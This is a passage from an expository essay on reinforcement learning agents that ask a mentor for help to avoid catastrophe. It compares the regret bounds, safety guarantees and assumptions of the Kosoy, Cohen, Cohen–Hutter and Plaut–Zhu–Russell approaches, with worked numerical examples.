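Write $h$ for the planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. With suitable choices of $\eta$ and $T$, total regret is at most of order $h^{3/4}$, and the number of requests is, with high probability, at most of order $h^{1/4}$. If the horizon grows from a hundred steps to a million, the bound on regret becomes a thousand times larger and the bound on requests ten times larger, so the bound on regret per step falls to a tenth of its earlier value. The result is strong because it counts regret from the start of the agent's life and compares the agent with the best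 policy rather than with the mentor.

The bound is much weaker for short horizons. With ten hypotheses, four actions and a mentor who takes the best action one time in ten, it doesn't rule out losing everything until the horizon exceeds 30 million steps, even if we set an unspecified constant to 1. The designer also has to choose the horizon in advance, and the environments must have finitely many states.

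The method does not extend to every environment. *Why DRL doesn’t work for arbitrary environments* gives a counterexample based on small losses far in the future, which the conditions on the mentor allow. A stricter condition could exclude such losses but, according to the post, might demand too much of the mentor.

### Asking when there is much to learn

Cohen and colleagues wanted an agent for all computable environments. They proved that an asymptotically optimal agent in this setting ends up destroyed or incapacitated unless the environment contains a Heaven. Their alternative, Mentee, leaves all deliberate exploration to a mentor. When the mentor isn't exploring for it, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

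Mentee asks when it expects to learn a lot. Its schedule resembles that of Inq, the information-seeking agent from an earlier section, but it considers what it would learn by following the mentor instead of by seeking information itself. For each number of steps $m$, it calculates $I_{m,k}$, the information that it expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor. This includes information about the environment and about the mentor's habits. The probability of asking is

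$$q=\sum_{m\ge1}\ \sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{c}{m}\,I_{m,k}\Big\},$$

where the constant $c$ determines how readily the agent asks. (Early in life, the inner sum goes back only as far as the agent's first step.) The weights add up to 1, so $q$ is never more than 1. Including recent estimates keeps the probability high for long enough that the mentor can complete a course of $m$ steps.

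Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the chance that Mentee asks for help goes to zero and its policy ends up at least as valuable as the mentor's. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If its probability of asking kept returning to some fixed positive level, it would eventually gain more than that. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can predict accurately how well the mentor's policy would do, and it would notice if its own were worse. The proof assumes that the agent's horizon does not keep growing.

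However, the guarantee uses the laxer way of counting, which starts from Mentee's current state, so it holds even if Mentee has fallen into a trap.

In 2020, Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a simulated ten-by-ten grid. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step once entered. Dispensers, which gave a reward of 1 three times in four, were equally common but at least five moves from the start. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee had only the information that, in each cell, the mentor chose among some subset of the four directions.

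Mentee earned more reward on average over 20 runs than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which all fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, which did not seek out the dispensers. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps (± 2.5 percentage points), and its probability of deferring fell slowly. It lost some reward because the mentor sometimes led it away from a dispenser and it was slow to return.

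The test shows that an agent can outperform a mentor who knows only what to avoid. But the case was favourable, because Mentee's prior gave every unvisited cell a one-in-four chance of being a trap. With such a large penalty, the agent had good reason to stay on familiar ground whenever it acted alone. The test did not include an ordinary Bayes-optimal agent, which might have survived just as well but found fewer dispensers.

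If Mentee's prior gives less weight to danger, it can make a fatal mistake while exploiting. In the example with the untried action, it compares an expected 0.8 with a guaranteed 0.5 and takes the new action the first time it doesn't ask the mentor. One in five such agents die. Mentee would take the action even if the mentor had already declined it a thousand times, because it keeps separate beliefs about the mentor and the world and so doesn't treat the mentor's avoidance as evidence of danger. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the agent's exploration is safe, and that the agent may still destroy itself by generalising badly.

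### Assuming the worst until a mentor shows otherwise

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this weakness by making the agent cautious when it acts alone. The agent collects possible environments, most probable first, until their total probability under its beliefs exceeds $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case performance across those environments.

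In the example, an agent with $\beta=0.95$ has to consider the world where the new action is fatal, so it values that action at 0 and keeps taking the old one. At $\beta=0.7$, it would consider only the more likely world and try the new action.

To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one possible environment and one possible mentor from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do there. It asks for help when the mentor's value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Suppose the agent believes the mentor would take the new action. It draws the safe world 80 per cent of the time and then compares the mentor's value of 1 with its own worst-case value of 0.5. If the margin is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, it is smaller than this difference a quarter of the time, so the agent asks on about one step in five. It also asks whenever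 its own worst-case value is 0.

This agent has the same two guarantees as Mentee, again counted from where it stands. It also has a guarantee of safety. Let $E$ be any event that a sufficiently simple program could recognise from the agent's history, such as a particular kind of explosion. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by itself. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true environment, and $c_E$ is the relative weight of a twin that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until $E$ happens, the twin fits the evidence as well as the truth does, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it on its list. Any plan that would cause $E$ immediately therefore has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses something else or, if nothing is better, asks.

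The dogmatic prior described earlier was harmful because it used this same device. Here the device is useful because the designer doesn't have to know which events are dangerous, and because the mentor can refute an unreasonable fear by causing the feared event and showing that nothing bad follows.

The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If the true environment has a prior probability of one half and the twin is a million times less likely, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.999999995. A value of 0.95 would guarantee nothing. The theorem also covers good events, so a very pessimistic agent will probably never make a discovery that requires an action its mentor would never take. It can still improve on the mentor in other ways. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions with rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the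 agent takes the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Computing all this is intractable except for very simple classes of environments, and Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as a model for practical approximations.

### Carrying knowledge between similar situations

A real agent hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice, so it needs to know when an old answer still applies. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations. Suppose $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $y$ in situation $x$ at step $t$, and $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action. They assume that

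$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

With $L=1$, using advice from a situation 0.01 away adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

The agent's chance of surviving its whole life is the product of its chances of surviving each step. Plaut and colleagues therefore require its total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to go to zero as life gets longer, not just the average extra risk per step.

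Similarity alone does not let an agent avoid catastrophe while rarely asking for help. A counterexample is a world with many small sections, in each of which one of two actions is safe and the other slightly dangerous. Advice about one section is no help in the next. Suppose a life has a million steps, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks only 1,000 times. With $L=1$, a wrong guess never carries a risk of more than one in 20,000, but the agent guesses so often that its chance of surviving is only about one in 77,000. The mentor would survive for certain. In general, if the share of steps on which an agent asks goes to zero, its chance of catastrophe in the worst world of this kind goes to one.

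The mentor's policy must therefore also be simple enough to learn, such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than some fixed distance", where only the distance is unknown. More formally, the agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations to which policies in the class can give every combination of two answers, such as "brake" and "don't brake". It is 1 for braking rules of this form. The situations must also have some randomness, or the class must meet a stricter condition.

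In a later paper, Plaut and colleagues build the agent in three steps. Each step turns a method for an easier problem into a method for a harder one.

The analysis starts with ordinary online learning, where the agent predicts the mentor's action at every step and then sees it. Good algorithms for this already exist. The first change is that the agent asks the mentor on only about $k$ of its $T$ steps, chosen at random, and learns only from those. This increases its number of mistakes by a factor of up to about $T/k$.

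In the second step, the agent compares its current situation with earlier ones in which it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor took the action the agent now intends to take. If the nearest of these is farther away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks again. It can still be wrong in a familiar situation, but each such mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk, so the total extra risk is at most $L\varepsilon$ times the number of these mistakes.

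The third step leaves the algorithm unchanged. The paper proves that for any algorithm with this guarantee, the loss in total reward is at most $T+1$ times the bound on extra risk. The guarantee holds no matter which changes of state count as catastrophes, so the agent must end up in much the same states as the mentor would.

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the paper's formulas give about 32,000 random requests for help and about 32 mistakes for an agent with a life of a million steps and situations that vary in one dimension. With a threshold of 0.001 and $L=1$, the agent's extra risk is about 3.2 per cent, so its regret is about 32,000 out of a possible reward of a million. For situations with $n$ dimensions, both regret and the number of requests grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$.

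This answers a question that the 2024 paper left open. The agent's performance, counted from the start of life, approaches the mentor's, and the agent needs help on a shrinking share of steps, even though its world has infinitely many states and some of its mistakes are irreversible. But the rates are poor when situations vary in many ways. With ten dimensions, the same formula implies that the agent asks for help on more than half the steps in a life of a million steps, and that this share doesn't fall to 1 per cent until life lasts $10^{44}$ steps. The paper suggests that a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the need for help.

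The agent also has to measure similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built. If the agent mistakes an icy road for a wet one, it will apply the advice for wet roads without asking for help.

### What each result assumes

| Agent | Environment | Mentor | Reward guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | One of a finite list, with finitely many states | Never enters a trap, sometimes takes the best action | Close to the best policy, from the start of life |
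| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | Any computable environment | Trusted not to cause the feared harm, follows a policy the agent considers possible | At least the mentor's level in the end, from where the agent stands |
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | One of a countable class | As for Mentee | As for Mentee |
| Plaut and colleagues | Possibly infinite, with advice that carries over between similar states | Follows a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Close to the mentor, from the start of life |

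Only Kosoy's agent is sure to approach the best possible performance, and it needs the strictest assumptions about both the environment and the mentor.

### Absent, slow and mistaken mentors

All these agents rely on the mentor answering at once. If a backup driver takes two seconds to react, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres in that time. An agent that has to wait needs a safe default action until the mentor answers.

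The pessimistic agent must ask the mentor when every action has a worst-case value of 0. If the mentor doesn't answer, the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another.

It is also hard to say when a mentor could safely leave. Mentee and the pessimistic agent ask for help less and less often, but their guarantees don't specify when they will have learned enough. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to bringing up children. For years, parents try to arrange a child's world so that mistakes may break an arm but not a neck, hoping the child will later recognise dangers too serious to investigate.

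A mentor who makes mistakes can kill the agent directly. If each answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, an agent that asks a hundred times has a 9.5 per cent chance of dying from the advice.

A mentor's mistake can be worse if the agent survives it, because the agent may learn to repeat it. Suppose a mentor takes a shortcut that is fatal one time in a hundred, and survives. Kosoy's agent believes that the mentor never takes such risks, so it rules out every hypothesis in which the shortcut is dangerous. It may then use the shortcut every day, which would give it about a 50% chance of dying within 69 trips.

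The guarantee from Plaut and colleagues is less strict because it only compares the agent with the mentor. If the mentor has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance will be not much above 1 per cent, provided its life is long enough. If the mentor is almost certain to cause one, the guarantee is worthless. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better not to use the agent at all where no reliably safe mentor exists.

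### Dangers the mentor does not recognise

A mentor can avoid a danger without knowing that it exists. For example, a technician may always shut down a machine in the same order, unaware that another order would make it explode. The technician might approve the other order if an agent proposed it, but would shut the machine down safely if the agent asked them to do it.

This is a good reason to let the mentor act instead of only vetoing the agent's proposals. Cohen and colleagues agree that a veto is better when the mentor can recognise risky actions, because it interferes less with an otherwise successful agent. But they think that in complex environments, mentors often stay safe only because dangerous sequences of actions are too complicated or unfamiliar for them to try.

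The agents differ in how well they preserve this accidental safety. Kosoy's agent refuses an action if the mentor would never take it under any one of the remaining hypotheses, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take such an action either. Mentee has no such restriction when it acts alone, so it might try the other order if it expected to save a few minutes.

An agent that stays within its mentor's habits can't protect anyone from a danger that the mentor doesn't know how to avoid. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* assumes that the mentor can already avoid any catastrophe, which it concedes is unrealistic for humans. Its method is therefore unsuitable for an AI meant to prevent catastrophes that people cannot prevent alone. A later version of the theory allows the mentor to lose some long-run value while a catastrophe is approaching. The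 bound on regret then depends on how often catastrophes occur and how long the best policy takes to end the danger.

### Is a mentor just someone else's prior?

For a single choice, a mentor doesn't remove the need for a good prior, because the necessary knowledge is now in the mentor's head. In Heaven or Hell, an agent whose mentor is right 99 per cent of the time expects to lose $T/100$, the same as an agent with no mentor but a correct prior that gives one choice a 99 per cent chance of being right.

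Kosoy treats delegation as a way of passing on prior knowledge. Human knowledge is often complex, partly intuitive and hard to write down. A mentor doesn't have to write it down, and needs to apply it only to situations that arise. In a grid of a hundred cells, a designer might have to classify 400 possible moves in advance, while a mentor only has to choose a safe move from the agent's current cell. I think this helps in practice, but somebody still has to have the knowledge.

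The agent still needs a prior about the mentor. Kosoy's agent has to assume that the mentor never enters a trap, and the agent designed by Plaut and colleagues has to know what kind of policy the mentor follows. If two mentors stand at the fork between Heaven and Hell and point in opposite directions, the agent can't tell which path is safe unless it knows how their earlier advice turned out.
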